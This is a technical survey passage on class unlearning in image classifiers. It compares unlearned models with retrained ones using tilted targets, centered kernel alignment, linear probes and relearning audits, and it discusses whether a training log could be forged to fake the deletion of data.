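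Training lasts ten epochs. Retained images keep their true labels, and forgotten images get the tilted target. Apart from the relative weight of the two sums, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{x \in D_f} \sum_{k \neq f} q^*_k(x) \log p_\theta(k \mid x).$$

### What the theory proves

Wang and colleagues justify this formula by fixing the average similarity $c = \sum_k q_k s_k$ that the target should have. Among all distributions $q$ over the retained classes with that average, they look for the one closest to the original output $p$, meaning the one with the smallest $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. They show in their first proposition that the solution is always a tilted distribution $q_\beta$, with exactly one $\beta$ for each attainable $c$.

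The proof has three steps. Because $q$ gives the forget class nothing,

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \tilde p) - \log(1 - p_f),$$

and the last term doesn't depend on $q$. The closest distribution to $p$ is therefore also the closest to $\tilde p$. Next, a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint gives $\log(q_k / \tilde p_k) = \beta s_k + \text{constant}$, which is the tilted formula. Finally, let $m(\beta)$ be the average similarity under the tilt $\beta$. Its derivative is the variance of the scores under $q_\beta$, which is positive unless all the scores are equal. So $m$ rises steadily from the lowest score to the highest and passes each value in between once.

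This justifies the shape of the correction but not its size, since nobody knows $c$ without retraining. It also doesn't show that retrained models follow the formula.

A second proposition says when tilting helps. Let $p^t$ be the retrained model's distribution for the image, with average similarity $c_t$, and let $F(\beta) = \text{KL}(p^t \,\|\, q_\beta)$ be the remaining error. Then

$$F'(\beta) = m(\beta) - c_t.$$

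The error is a convex function of the tilt and is lowest where the two average similarities are equal. A small positive tilt reduces the error exactly when $c_t > m(0)$, that is, when the retrained model gives similar classes more probability than rescaling does. If the retrained model gives most of the probability to a class that the scores rank low, a positive tilt makes the target worse.

Suppose a retrained model gives our car probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The average similarity under these probabilities is 0.525, compared with 0.408 after rescaling, so tilting helps. The error is about 0.20 with no tilt and 0.02 with a tilt of 5, which is slightly too large; 3.7 would match almost exactly. The tilted target becomes worse than the plain rescaled one when the tilt exceeds roughly 8.7. Wang and colleagues prove a general lower limit on how far past the best value the tilt can go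 before this happens, but computing it also requires the retrained model's probabilities.

### How strong a tilt

Wang and colleagues tested five tilts on the removal of "automobile" from a ResNet-18:

| Tilt $\beta$ | CMIA | Ordinary membership inference | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.2% | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 76.1% | 98.9% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 82.1% | 97.7% | 94.3% |
| 15 | 87.8% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
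| 20 | 98.6% | 98.7% | 77.7% |
| Retrained | 90.1% | 100% | 94.6% |

With no tilt, the model gets the best score on ordinary membership inference and the worst on CMIA. With a tilt of 20, CMIA is 8.5 points higher than the retrained model's. At the default tilt of 10, it is 82.1%, which is too low by about the same amount. The paper rejects 20 only because it reduces accuracy. If the goal is to match retraining, 15 looks better than the default. Its average absolute gap from the retrained model, over the three columns and forget accuracy, is 1.4 points, compared with 2.7 for a tilt of 10.

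It is less clear whether the tilt itself causes the jump from 47.2% to 82.1%. The real scores are much closer together than those in the worked example, because the cosines for truck, ship and airplane are almost equal. If all nine retained classes started with equal shares, the default tilt would raise truck's share only from 0.11 to 0.15. For the example car, truck's share would rise from 0.50 to about 0.53. Small shifts like these can still cause a large change in the score on a threshold test like CMIA if many cars lie near the threshold.

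Another ablation is harder to explain this way. With an inverse temperature of 0.5 instead of 5, the scores are nearly uniform, and a tilt of 10 would raise truck's share from 0.111 to only about 0.114. The target is then almost the same as with no tilt, yet CMIA was 81.4%, a difference of 34 points from the run without a tilt. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Ten weight vectors span at most ten dimensions, so runs that keep 16, 32 or 64 principal components should differ only by chance, and they scored 83.5%, 82.1% and 83.5%. Either the run without a tilt differed in some other way, or the code doesn't quite follow the formula. The ablations are good evidence that a very strong tilt overshoots, but weaker evidence that the default tilt brings the model close to retraining.

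### An average that lets errors cancel

Wang and colleagues summarise each method by an "average gap" to the retrained model over four measures: retained accuracy, forget accuracy, ordinary membership inference and CMIA. They average the signed differences, so an excess on one measure offsets a shortfall on another. For TREW on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, retained accuracy is 0.55 points too low, membership inference 2.35 too low, and CMIA about 0.54 too high. The signed average is

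$$\frac{-0.55 + 0 - 2.35 + 0.54}{4} = -0.59,$$

while the average of the absolute gaps is 0.86.

On VGG19, the choice between signed and absolute averages changes which variant does better. TREW is closer to zero on the signed average ($-0.52$, against $-0.63$ for TREW-2R), but TREW-2R is closer on the absolute average (0.63, against 0.79 for TREW). The effect is largest for gradient ascent, which still labels 14.4% of the forgotten images correctly on VGG19. That failure enters the signed sum as a positive number and improves the average, so the signed gap is $-15.4$ points while the absolute gap is 22.6.

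TREW still leads the older methods after the correction. The best of them on VGG19, fine-tuning, has a gap of 5.4 points with or without the correction, because it falls short of the retrained model on all three measures where the two differ.

### Separate scores for each image

TREW uses the same similarity scores for every car, though a pickup resembles a truck more than a convertible does. Wang and colleagues therefore tried computing separate scores for each image, based on the distance from its representation to the average representation of each retained class. The results were worse. CMIA fell from 82.1% to 65.6%, ordinary membership inference from 97.7% to 93.9%, and retained accuracy by nearly a point.

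A likely reason is that the distances come from the original network, which learned to group all cars in one cluster, away from trucks. Small differences between cars within that cluster may reflect noise more than resemblance. The experiment also kept the settings chosen for shared scores. CMIA counts only how many cars pass as trucks, so identifying the right cars could not have improved the result.

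### One class after another

Deletion requests rarely arrive together, and errors from one removal can carry over into the next. *DISCERN* (2026) treats sequential removal as a separate problem, in which the model must forget the current class, must not recover classes it forgot earlier, and must stay accurate on the rest.

Wang and colleagues applied TREW repeatedly on CIFAR-100, each time starting from the model that the previous removal had produced. They also removed groups of classes in one go, with a target of zero for every class in the group:

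| Classes removed | Retained accuracy, one by one | Retained accuracy, together | CMIA, one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 74.1% | 77.0% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 72.6% | 74.8% | 87.1% |

Forget accuracy stayed at zero throughout. Removing classes one by one hurt retained accuracy more. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in CMIA to accumulating error, and suggest that later steps disturb the features of classes removed earlier. That is plausible, but the published score averages over all the removed classes and doesn't separate early from late ones. The classes also differ between rows, and the target scores from retrained models are missing.

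The errors to copy can change when the owner removes classes one after another. If "automobile" goes first and "truck" second, a model that has learned to classify cars as trucks must then assign cars to another class. The owner may have deleted the car images by then, so the second step works for cars only if their predictions change along with those for trucks.

### Removed or only hidden?

A company could keep the original network and add a small program that replaces the network's answer with the tilted probabilities whenever the network recognises a car. An outsider would see roughly what a retrained model shows, but the network would still contain everything it had learned about cars, and every replaced answer would depend on that information. TREW doesn't build such a program, but its loss would be just as low if it did, because the loss depends only on outputs.

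The June 2025 version of Wang and colleagues' paper comes close to a real example. It describes a variant that reweights the network's outputs and leaves its feature layers unchanged. U-LiRA, an attack on outputs, was right 73.1% of the time against this variant and 71.1% against the one that fine-tuned the whole network. Its accuracy was similar on both, although only fine-tuning could change the features the network computes from an image.

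Zhou and colleagues tried to rule out a cosmetic change by freezing the final layer, so that all unlearning had to happen in the features. DELETE still reached 0% accuracy on forgotten test images and 95.4% on retained ones. Boundary Expanding failed, with 69.6% on forgotten test images and 39.1% on retained ones, which suggests that it normally works mostly through the final layer. DELETE's result shows that the features of cars moved far enough for the old final layer to misclassify them. Those features may still form a separate group that a newly trained layer could detect, and Kim and colleagues warn that methods with good output scores often leave the features close to the original model's.

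Some users may not need a model to copy the retrained model's errors. Nahass and colleagues want to stop outdated data, such as images from retired scanners, from shaping a medical model's predictions, so they require the model to misclassify the forgotten images whether or not a retrained model would. They accept retraining as the standard when a person asks for deletion. Their requirement is easier to check, but it doesn't specify which wrong answer the model should give. One of their datasets sorts brain scans into three kinds of tumour and "normal", and a model that labelled every forgotten tumour "normal" would fully meet the requirement.

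## Measurements inside the network: features and relearning compared with retrained models

TREW and DELETE train a network toward chosen outputs, but many sets of internal features can produce the same outputs. Someone who has the network's weights can compare its features directly with those of retrained models.

### Equal outputs from different features

A ResNet-18 computes a representation of 512 numbers for each image, and its final layer turns them into ten logits. Ten numbers can't record everything in 512, so the representation can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. *Erased, but Not Gone* bases a short proof on this. Let $W$ be the final layer's weights and $h_r(x)$ the retrained model's representation of image $x$. Choose a vector $z_0 \neq 0$ with $W z_0 = 0$, and suppose that an unlearned model has the same final layer and the representation

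$$h_u(x) = \begin{cases} h_r(x) + z_0 & \text{if } x \in D_f, \\ h_r(x) & \text{if } x \in D_r. \end{cases}$$

Then $W h_u(x) = W h_r(x)$ for every training image, so the two models give the same outputs on all of them. But the features of every forgotten image contain $z_0$, which anyone with access to the features can check for.

The proof shows only that such a model can exist, not that any unlearning method produces one. A user who sees only outputs could not exploit the mark, but it matters when a developer publishes the weights or gives them to an auditor.

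Two networks can also have different features without differing in any way that matters. If we rotate all the representations and rotate the final layer's weights to match, every output stays the same, and so does every distance between the representations of two images. Networks trained from different random seeds differ partly in this way. Feature 17 may respond to wheels in one network and to fur in another, so comparing their vectors number by number would reveal little.

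### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing how two models relate images to each other. Feed the same $n$ images to both models. Put the representations from one model in the rows of a matrix $X$ and those from the other in the rows of $Y$, and subtract each column's average. The product $XX^\top$ is then a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and its entry for a pair of images is large when the first model represents the two images alike. CKA measures how well the two tables agree:

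$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}.$$

The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their sizes. The result is 1 if the tables are the same up to scale, and close to 0 if the two models group the images in unrelated ways. Rotating the features doesn't change the result. With only one feature per model, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' values.

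A high CKA score doesn't establish that two models have equivalent features. The directions in which the features vary most dominate the score, so a small but revealing feature can have almost no effect on it. CKA also subtracts the average features, which removes any constant shift. If we computed it on the forgotten images alone, the model in the proof would score a perfect 1, because the features of all those images moved by the same $z_0$.

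### Ten retrained models as a reference

*Erased, but Not Gone* compares an unlearned model's CKA with the scores of separately retrained models. Its main experiment removes "airplane" from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and retrains ten networks with different seeds. The retraining took just under an hour on one graphics processor. An eleventh retrained network, the held-out model, is the control. The table gives each model's average CKA with the ten.

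| Model | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy | CKA, forgotten images | CKA, retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 0.630 | 0.891 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.627 | 0.915 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 84.3% | 0.443 | 0.750 |
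| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| UNSIR | 0% | 27.6% | 0.017 | 0.044 |

SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set. Both POUR methods target the features directly, and POUR-P does this by projecting only the final representation. The version of Amnesiac used here appears to be the random-label one.

To decide whether a gap is real, the study computes CKA for all 45 pairs of retrained models, which gives a range of 0.777 to 0.836 on the forgotten images. It then resamples the ten models 10,000 times and checks how often the model under test falls outside the resulting range. A rate of at least 95% counts as a detected difference, a rate of at most 5% as no sign of one, and anything in between as inconclusive. The held-out model fell outside the range 0.09% of the time, and all seven unlearned models fell outside it every time. Falling inside the range doesn't prove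 that a model has forgotten.

The study applies the same rule to five other measures. On one, even the held-out model's result was inconclusive, with a rate of 18%. A single control can't show how often the rule gives false alarms, but the gaps in CKA on the forgotten images are too large for this to matter much. All the networks also started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which probably makes the retrained models more alike and the range narrower than fully random starts would.

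The original model's row is the most useful for judging the methods. SSD closes only about a tenth of the distance between the original and the held-out model, and the POUR methods close a little over a fifth. SCRUB ends up further from the retrained models than the original model was. On the retained images, the original model is already about as close to the retrained models as they are to each other, so unlearning had nothing to correct there. SCRUB still lowered the score on these images from 0.916 to 0.819, although its retained accuracy was slightly above the held-out model's.

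These experiments don't quite demonstrate the situation in the proof, where the features differ although the outputs agree. The study checked outputs only through accuracy and a membership inference attack, and the attack's scores already differed between models, at 26.3% on the held-out retrained model, 40.2% on SCRUB and 4.9% on SSD. SCRUB also failed CMIA in the experiments on cars. The results are good evidence that forget accuracy misses differences inside the network, but a better test of the outputs might have identified many of the same models.

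The study also measures whether unlearning moves the average representation in the same direction as retraining does. On forgotten images it mostly does, with a cosine of 0.925 for SCRUB and 0.956 for the held-out model. On retained images, SCRUB's cosine is $-0.280$, against 0.543 for the held-out model, and SCRUB's average moved 4.6 times as far. The cosine compares representations coordinate by coordinate, so the features must correspond across networks. The shared starting weights probably ensure this on CIFAR-10. The paper lists no pretrained weights for its CIFAR-100 networks, so the direction results for those networks are harder to interpret.

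*Erased, but Not Gone* also argues that the remaining difference lies mainly along the direction in which retraining moves the forgotten images. Its controls support this for the POUR methods but not for SSD. The POUR methods agree less with retrained models along that direction than along random ones, while SSD's agreement is about the same along both.

### One hundred classes of ImageNet

When Kim and colleagues removed 100 random classes in an ImageNet experiment, all nine unlearning methods left the model's features closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's.

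Some closeness to the original is hard to avoid, because every method starts from its weights. The question also depends on retrained models resembling each other more than they resemble the original. They did for airplanes on CIFAR-10, scoring about 0.80 with each other and 0.58 with the original, but Kim and colleagues give no score for two separately retrained ImageNet models. Their original and retrained models were already very similar, with a CKA of 0.898 on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. Pseudo-labelling, which gives each forgotten image the most probable retained label, raised the similarity to the retrained model to 0.916. That almost reaches the target if two retrained models would score 0.92, but covers only about a fifth of the distance if they would score 0.99.

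Kim and colleagues also ran the methods with every layer frozen except the last, which leaves the original model's features unchanged. Full unlearning produced features very similar to the original's and only slightly better accuracy-based scores (AGL), so much of the useful change must be in the last layer. They call this a shortcut because changing the last layer is the easiest way to satisfy a loss that depends only on outputs. The exceptions were gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn, which drastically changed the features (CKA with the retrained model was below 0.11) and also ruined accuracy on the retained classes.

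Removing random classes is a weak test because the network can learn much the same features from similar classes that remain. Kim and colleagues therefore also chose for removal the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to those in CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They then measured how well each model's features identify the species. They predicted the species in each test photograph by a majority vote among the five photographs with the most similar representations.

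| Model | Bird accuracy, 100 random classes removed | Bird accuracy, 100 bird-like classes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Retrained | 36.9% | 23.9% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 43.3% | 37.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 39.0% | 34.5% |
| DUCK | 39.0% | 33.6% |
| Contrastive unlearning | 33.9% | 13.7% |
| SCRUB | 42.2% | 5.3% |

DUCK moves the representation of each forgotten image toward the centre of the nearest wrong class, and contrastive unlearning separates the representations of forgotten images from those of the retained images.

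This result is easier to interpret than the CKA scores. A network that never saw the bird-like classes identifies 23.9% of the birds, while one unlearned with pseudo-labelling identifies 37.3%, although its forget accuracy is only 0.7%. Something it learned from the forgotten classes still helps it tell birds apart. Repeated runs of these models in the random setting varied by about half a point or less, so the 13-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Contrastive unlearning and SCRUB removed too much, damaging features that a retrained model would have learned from other animals.

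CKA summarises a whole set of images, so it can't check whether a model has forgotten one particular record. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) measures each record separately. It takes the cosine similarity between a record's representations in the unlearned and the retrained model, averages this over the forgotten records, and subtracts the median for the retained ones. It trains the original and the retrained model from the same seed so that the vectors are comparable. On ten tabular datasets, four methods passed the usual output tests, but the difference was significantly below zero in 10 of 12 combinations of method and forget-set size. The effects are small, and in a simpler version of the analysis, using the mean instead of the median for the retained records cut the number of significant combinations from 12 to 3. The experiments also remove random records rather than classes.

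### Training a new final layer

A linear probe directly tests whether features still distinguish the forgotten class. The experimenter freezes the features, trains a new final layer on labelled images of all the classes, including the forgotten one, and measures the layer's accuracy. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* did this for several methods. It also used the nearest-centre rule, which assigns each image to the class whose average representation is closest. The figures below are accuracies on the forgotten class in experiments that removed one class.

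| Model | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-10, nearest centre | CIFAR-100, probe | CIFAR-100, nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 47.1% | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 93.7% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 80.3% | 79.0% | 87.2% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 55.3% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| SVD | 61.8% | 34.5% | 67.0% | 64.8% |

All of these models except the original had a forget accuracy of zero, or 0.2% for SCRUB on CIFAR-100. The retrained model never saw the class, but a new final layer still recognises 77% of the class's images on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, this probe does better on the retrained model than on the original. Without the row for retraining, all the unlearned models would seem to have kept the class.

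*An Illusion of Unlearning?* attributes this to features learned from some classes transferring to others. Suppose a network trained without cars has one feature for wheels and another for cargo beds. A car has wheels but no cargo bed, a combination found in no retained class. The old final layer was never trained to use this combination, but a new one, the probe, can learn it from labelled cars. The probe's accuracy on cars therefore comes partly from the car images in its own training set. Only a score above the retrained model's suggests that the features contain more information about cars than training on the other classes would have produced.

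By that standard, SalUn and random labels clearly exceed the retrained model on CIFAR-10, while SCRUB is close to it. On CIFAR-100, no method in the table scores higher than the retrained model on the probe. Accuracy on one class is an imperfect measure because a probe can raise it by predicting that class too often. On the retrained CIFAR-10 network, adding the tenth class cut accuracy on the retained classes from 94.7% to 90.5%.

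*Erased, but Not Gone* found a much lower figure for a retrained CIFAR-10 model, 45.1%. Its networks started from pretrained weights, and its probe trained for only ten epochs at a low learning rate, which may have been too short. The studies probably differ in other ways too. In each study, though, SCRUB scored within three points of the retrained control, so the comparison is more stable than the raw score. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, SSD scored 70.2% and POUR-P 83.4%. POUR-P therefore looks much worse than SCRUB on the probe, although it was closer to retraining on CKA. A probe tests whether a straight boundary can separate the forgotten class, whereas CKA compares the whole arrangement of the images.

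*An Illusion of Unlearning?* also tested how little of a network needs to change. On CIFAR-10, training only the final layer on random labels gave a forget accuracy of zero and a retained accuracy of 93.4%, slightly better than training the whole network. The paper explains this with neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training in which the representations of each class $k$ gather at their average $\mu_k$, the averages of the $K$ classes lie equally far apart, and each class's final-layer weights point toward its own average. If gradient ascent removes class $k$ while the features stay fixed, the weights of class $k$ come to point away from $\mu_k$, and those of each retained class $i$ become proportional to $\alpha\mu_i + \beta\mu_k$.

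This idealised solution also predicts where the forgotten images go. With averages of length one, the score of retained class $i$ for a forgotten image is proportional to

$$(\alpha\mu_i + \beta\mu_k)\cdot\mu_k = \beta - \frac{\alpha}{K-1},$$

which is the same for every retained class. The model would thus spread a car's probability evenly over the other nine classes, unlike a retrained model. Real features are not perfectly equidistant, so real unlearned models can still favour some classes.

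To remove more from the features, the paper proposes tying each class's final-layer weights to that class's average representation during unlearning. With this change, UNSIR's probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 31.2%. The paper counts scores below the retrained model's 77.4% as an improvement. If the goal is retrain equivalence, 31.2% is 46 points too low, and the resulting model's forget accuracy is 12.9% instead of zero.

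### Relearning from a few images

Relearning tests measure how easily a model can recover the forgotten class. *Erased, but Not Gone* fine-tuned models on five airplane images and counted the epochs until they recognised 90% of the test airplanes. Seven of ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 epochs. SSD took 25 to 35 epochs in three runs, and POUR-D reached 90% in two of three runs, after 15 to 16 epochs.

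Speed alone is misleading in this test, because a model that trains only on airplanes can reach high accuracy on them by labeling every image an airplane. SCRUB reached 90% in four or five epochs, but its accuracy on the retained classes was 0%. At the point of recovery, retained accuracy was 79 to 83% for SSD and 36 to 58% for the retrained models. SSD therefore relearned airplanes faster than networks that had never been trained on them, and with less damage to the other classes. Amnesiac did not recover the class within the limit.

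Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure relearning in more detail. They train the unlearned model on the forget set again and sum, over the training steps, how far its error remains above the final level. Their method tries to maximize this total. A retrained model also benefits from what it learned about other classes when it learns the forget set, so an unlearned model equivalent to it would match its total rather than reach the largest possible one.

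The Prototypical Relearning Attack, which Ha, Park and Yoon (2025) present in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, avoids retraining the network. The attacker averages the representations of a few forgotten images and uses this average, the prototype, to rebuild the final-layer weights of the forgotten class. To see why an average can serve as weights, write out the squared distance between a representation $h$ and a prototype $c$:

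$$-\|h - c\|^2 = 2c \cdot h - \|c\|^2 - \|h\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so choosing the nearest prototype is equivalent to using a final layer with weights $2c$ and bias $-\|c\|^2$. The attack mixes these weights and biases with the unlearned model's existing ones. It works well when the forgotten images still form a tight group. The ICML summary of *Unlearning's Blind Spots* concludes that "just a handful of images" can recover the erased information. But we need to compare the result with a retrained model's response to the same attack to tell whether that information remained from the original training.

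### The excess over a retrained model

Dehghani and colleagues ran that control. They also developed an audit that requires no images for training, only the unlearned model's weights and the identity of the forgotten class. It draws random vectors in the representation space and classifies them with the model's final layer. For each retained class, it keeps the label on the vectors classified most confidently and relabels those classified least confidently as the forgotten class. It then trains only the final layer on this artificial set and tests the resulting model on real images.

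Random vectors can work because each training step adds some of them to the forgotten class's weights. If their average points in roughly the same direction as the average representation of real cars, the step also raises the automobile logit on real cars. The vectors don't need to resemble cars in any other way.

The audit's score combines two numbers. $R_f$ is the rise in forget accuracy, and $R_r$ is one minus any drop in retained accuracy. The relearning score is their harmonic mean,

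$$RS = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f},$$

and the excess $\Delta RS$ is that score minus the score of a model retrained without the same class. On CIFAR-10, the audit raised the average forget accuracy of retrained models from 0 to 32.7% and lowered their retained accuracy by 2.8 points. Those averages give a score of about 0.49. For DELETE they give about 0.96, so roughly half of its score is excess.

The table shows average forget accuracy after the audit on three datasets, and after the prototype attack with five real images on CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

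| Model | CIFAR-10, prototype attack | CIFAR-10, audit | CIFAR-100, audit | TinyImageNet, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 10.5% | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 4.8% | 32.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| SCRUB | 1.4% | 33.2% | 75.0% | 35.8% |
| Random labels | 41.5% | 71.6% | 81.9% | 49.6% |
| SalUn | 44.4% | 80.9% | 35.7% | 22.8% |
| DELETE | 75.9% | 95.2% | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 70.9% | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% |

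Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate an untrained network on the forgotten images.

On CIFAR-10, models unlearned with fine-tuning or SCRUB relearn the forgotten class no more easily than a retrained model does, while those unlearned with DELETE or Bad Teacher relearn it far more easily. Zhou and colleagues had shown that DELETE still works with a frozen final layer, so it changes the features. The audit shows that on CIFAR-10 the features of the forgotten images nonetheless stay clustered, and a new final layer can pick these images out almost perfectly. Random labels and SalUn started with forget accuracies of 12.8% and 8.4%, so relearning doesn't account for all of their final accuracy.

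The pattern doesn't fully hold on other datasets. On TinyImageNet, DELETE and SalUn score lower on average than the retrained model. The published excess doesn't show this because Dehghani and colleagues report the largest $\Delta RS$ among the tested classes. With ten classes and some random variation, the largest difference will usually be positive even if the average is zero or below. SalUn has a published excess of $+0.14$ on TinyImageNet, although its average accuracy after the audit is 16.6 points below the control. The largest score and the largest excess may also come from different classes, so the excess can't be calculated by subtracting one published score from another.

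The results also depend on the attack. On TinyImageNet, the prototype attack recovered only 4.2% of the forgotten images from retrained models but 48.4% from DELETE, while the audit ranked the two in the opposite order. On CIFAR-100, the prototype attack recovered 39.6% from retrained models. Each attack therefore needs its own retrained control on each dataset, and a low score on one attack doesn't rule out a large excess over the control on another.

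### What the clusters in the plots mean

Many papers also show the features as a scatter plot, usually made with t-SNE, which places images with similar representations near each other in two dimensions. The plots of retrained models seem to conflict. On CIFAR-10, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that cars merge with trucks. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, also on CIFAR-10, the retrained model's airplanes are diffuse, while SSD, Amnesiac and the POUR methods keep them in a separate cluster, much as the original model does. On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found that the forgotten classes still form distinct clusters in the retrained model. The models unlearned with gradient ascent, random labels or SalUn scattered those classes and looked least like the retrained model.

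A separate cluster can't prove a leak on its own, because a retrained model on ImageNet has one too. On CIFAR-10, however, it distinguishes some unlearned models from retrained ones.

The number and variety of retained classes probably explain much of this. A network trained on nine classes learns only the features that separate those nine, while one trained on 900 learns enough to tell many unfamiliar objects apart. The nearest-centre results in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* fit this explanation. When a model was retrained without one class, accuracy on that class was 47% on CIFAR-10, 70% on CIFAR-100 and 71% on TinyImageNet. When the study removed ten CIFAR-100 classes that made up two whole superclasses, accuracy fell to 43%. Examples of a forgotten class seem to cluster best when many other classes remain, including related ones.

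The plots by Kim and colleagues may exaggerate the contrast because they show only a random subset of the classes, to save computation. If a retrained model merged a forgotten breed of dog with a similar breed, and the plot left out the similar breed, the forgotten one would look like a separate cluster. This can't happen with CIFAR-10, because all ten classes fit in one plot.

A t-SNE plot can show whether images of a class tend to be each other's close neighbours. It is much less reliable for judging the distance between clusters, their size or their density, and its appearance changes with the settings and the random start. Each model also gets its own plot, so a cluster's position in one can't be compared with its position in another. In an example from Dehghani and colleagues, the plot and the audit agree. After "horse" was removed from CIFAR-10, Bad Teacher kept the horse images in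 a compact group, and the audit restored their accuracy to 99.8%. A variant of gradient ascent that also trains on retained images scattered the horse images, and their accuracy after the audit was only 11.0%.

Overlap in a plot can also mislead. In the retrained model from *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, most images of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class lay nearer to another class's centre, so the class would probably look mixed with others in a plot. The linear probe, using all 512 features, could still recognise most of the class's images.

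## Theory and experiments that question the retrained reference

All the tests described so far use retrained models as the control. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that closeness to a retrained model can't prove that data was deleted, because training with the data and training without it can produce the same parameters.

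### Forging a training log

Suppose a company must prove to a regulator that its model never trained on a certain image. It could submit a log of the training run, listing the parameters $w_i$ before each step and the batch of images used in that step. The regulator recomputes each step and accepts the log if every result is close enough to the next recorded parameters. The regulator has to allow some error because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

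A company that did use the image can forge such a log without changing the model. For every step that used the image, it draws other images at random, groups them into many candidate batches and computes the update each batch would produce. It then records the batch whose result is closest to the true $w_{i+1}$. Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST. With batches of 1,000 images, the recomputed parameters differed from the recorded ones by about $10^{-6}$. When they drew all the replacements from a pool of only 1,000 images, the error was still below $10^{-4}$.

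Large batches make forging easier because an update is an average over the batch. Let $\mu$ be the mean update from a single example and $\sigma^2$ its total variance. The average update $\bar g$ over $b$ examples then satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\|\bar g - \mu\| \ge \epsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}.$$

Two large batches from the same distribution will therefore both give updates close to $\mu$, and so close to each other, even if they share no images. Thudi and colleagues prove that the chance of being able to forge a whole log approaches one as the batches grow. They conclude that unlearning can be defined only by the algorithm, not by the final parameters or a log of them.

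### Whether a verifier would notice

A forgery is convincing only if its errors look like rounding errors. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of error in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They recomputed honest logs for four networks and found errors of at most about $10^{-6}$ at ordinary 32-bit precision. For LeNet on MNIST, the error was about $10^{-8}$ on the same graphics processor and $10^{-7}$ on a different one.

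Most forgeries were far worse. Replacing every image in a batch gave errors at least 10,000 times as large as the largest rounding error. Replacing a single image gave errors from about ten to nearly 100,000 times as large, depending on the image and the stage of training. If the network already classifies an image well, the image's gradient is tiny and another easy image can replace it. When the gradient is large, as it often is early in training, the forger finds no good replacement. Training normally uses each image once per epoch, so the forger has to replace it successfully in every epoch. The forgeries came closest with bfloat16, a low-precision number format, where replacing one image in a hundred gave errors from about one to ten times as large as the rounding errors.

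*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Baluta and co-authors, gives conditions under which nobody could have forged a given training step. A verifier can check these conditions efficiently, and they held at every step sampled in the experiments. In a talk on this work, Baluta suggests using this check in lawsuits over copyrighted training data.

According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta's group would accept no error, since the same software, hardware and random seeds should reproduce a run exactly. Suliman and colleagues confirmed exact reproduction on the same type of processor with deterministic settings. On a different processor, the same settings gave an error of about $10^{-6}$, so a zero-error rule would make a verifier without the original hardware reject genuine logs. The best forgeries by Thudi and colleagues had errors of the same size, so a verifier who tolerates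 $10^{-6}$ might accept some of them.

Exact forgery remains an open question. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues write it as a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. A usable solution must also have valid pixel values and labels, and they conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the size of the set of data that can reproduce a gradient to within $\epsilon$. The bound is $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data barely affects the gradient. If $d - r$ were 20 and $\epsilon$ were $10^{-6}$, the bound would be $10^{-60}$, so a random search would almost never find such data, though some may exist.

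### Forging the absence of a whole class

The theorem by Thudi and colleagues assumes that the original and replacement data come from the same distribution. Removing a class, such as cars, breaks this assumption. The mean update without cars differs from the mean update with them, and larger batches don't remove that difference.

The bias of the automobile output, the constant $b_{\text{auto}}$ in its logit, provides a simple check. With plain gradient descent and learning rate $\eta$, one training step changes it by

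$$\Delta b_{\text{auto}} = \eta\,\big(s - \bar p_{\text{auto}}\big),$$

where $s$ is the share of cars in the batch and $\bar p_{\text{auto}}$ is the average probability that the network gives to "automobile". Without cars, $s$ is zero and the bias can only fall. Any recorded step in which it rises must therefore have used images labelled "automobile".

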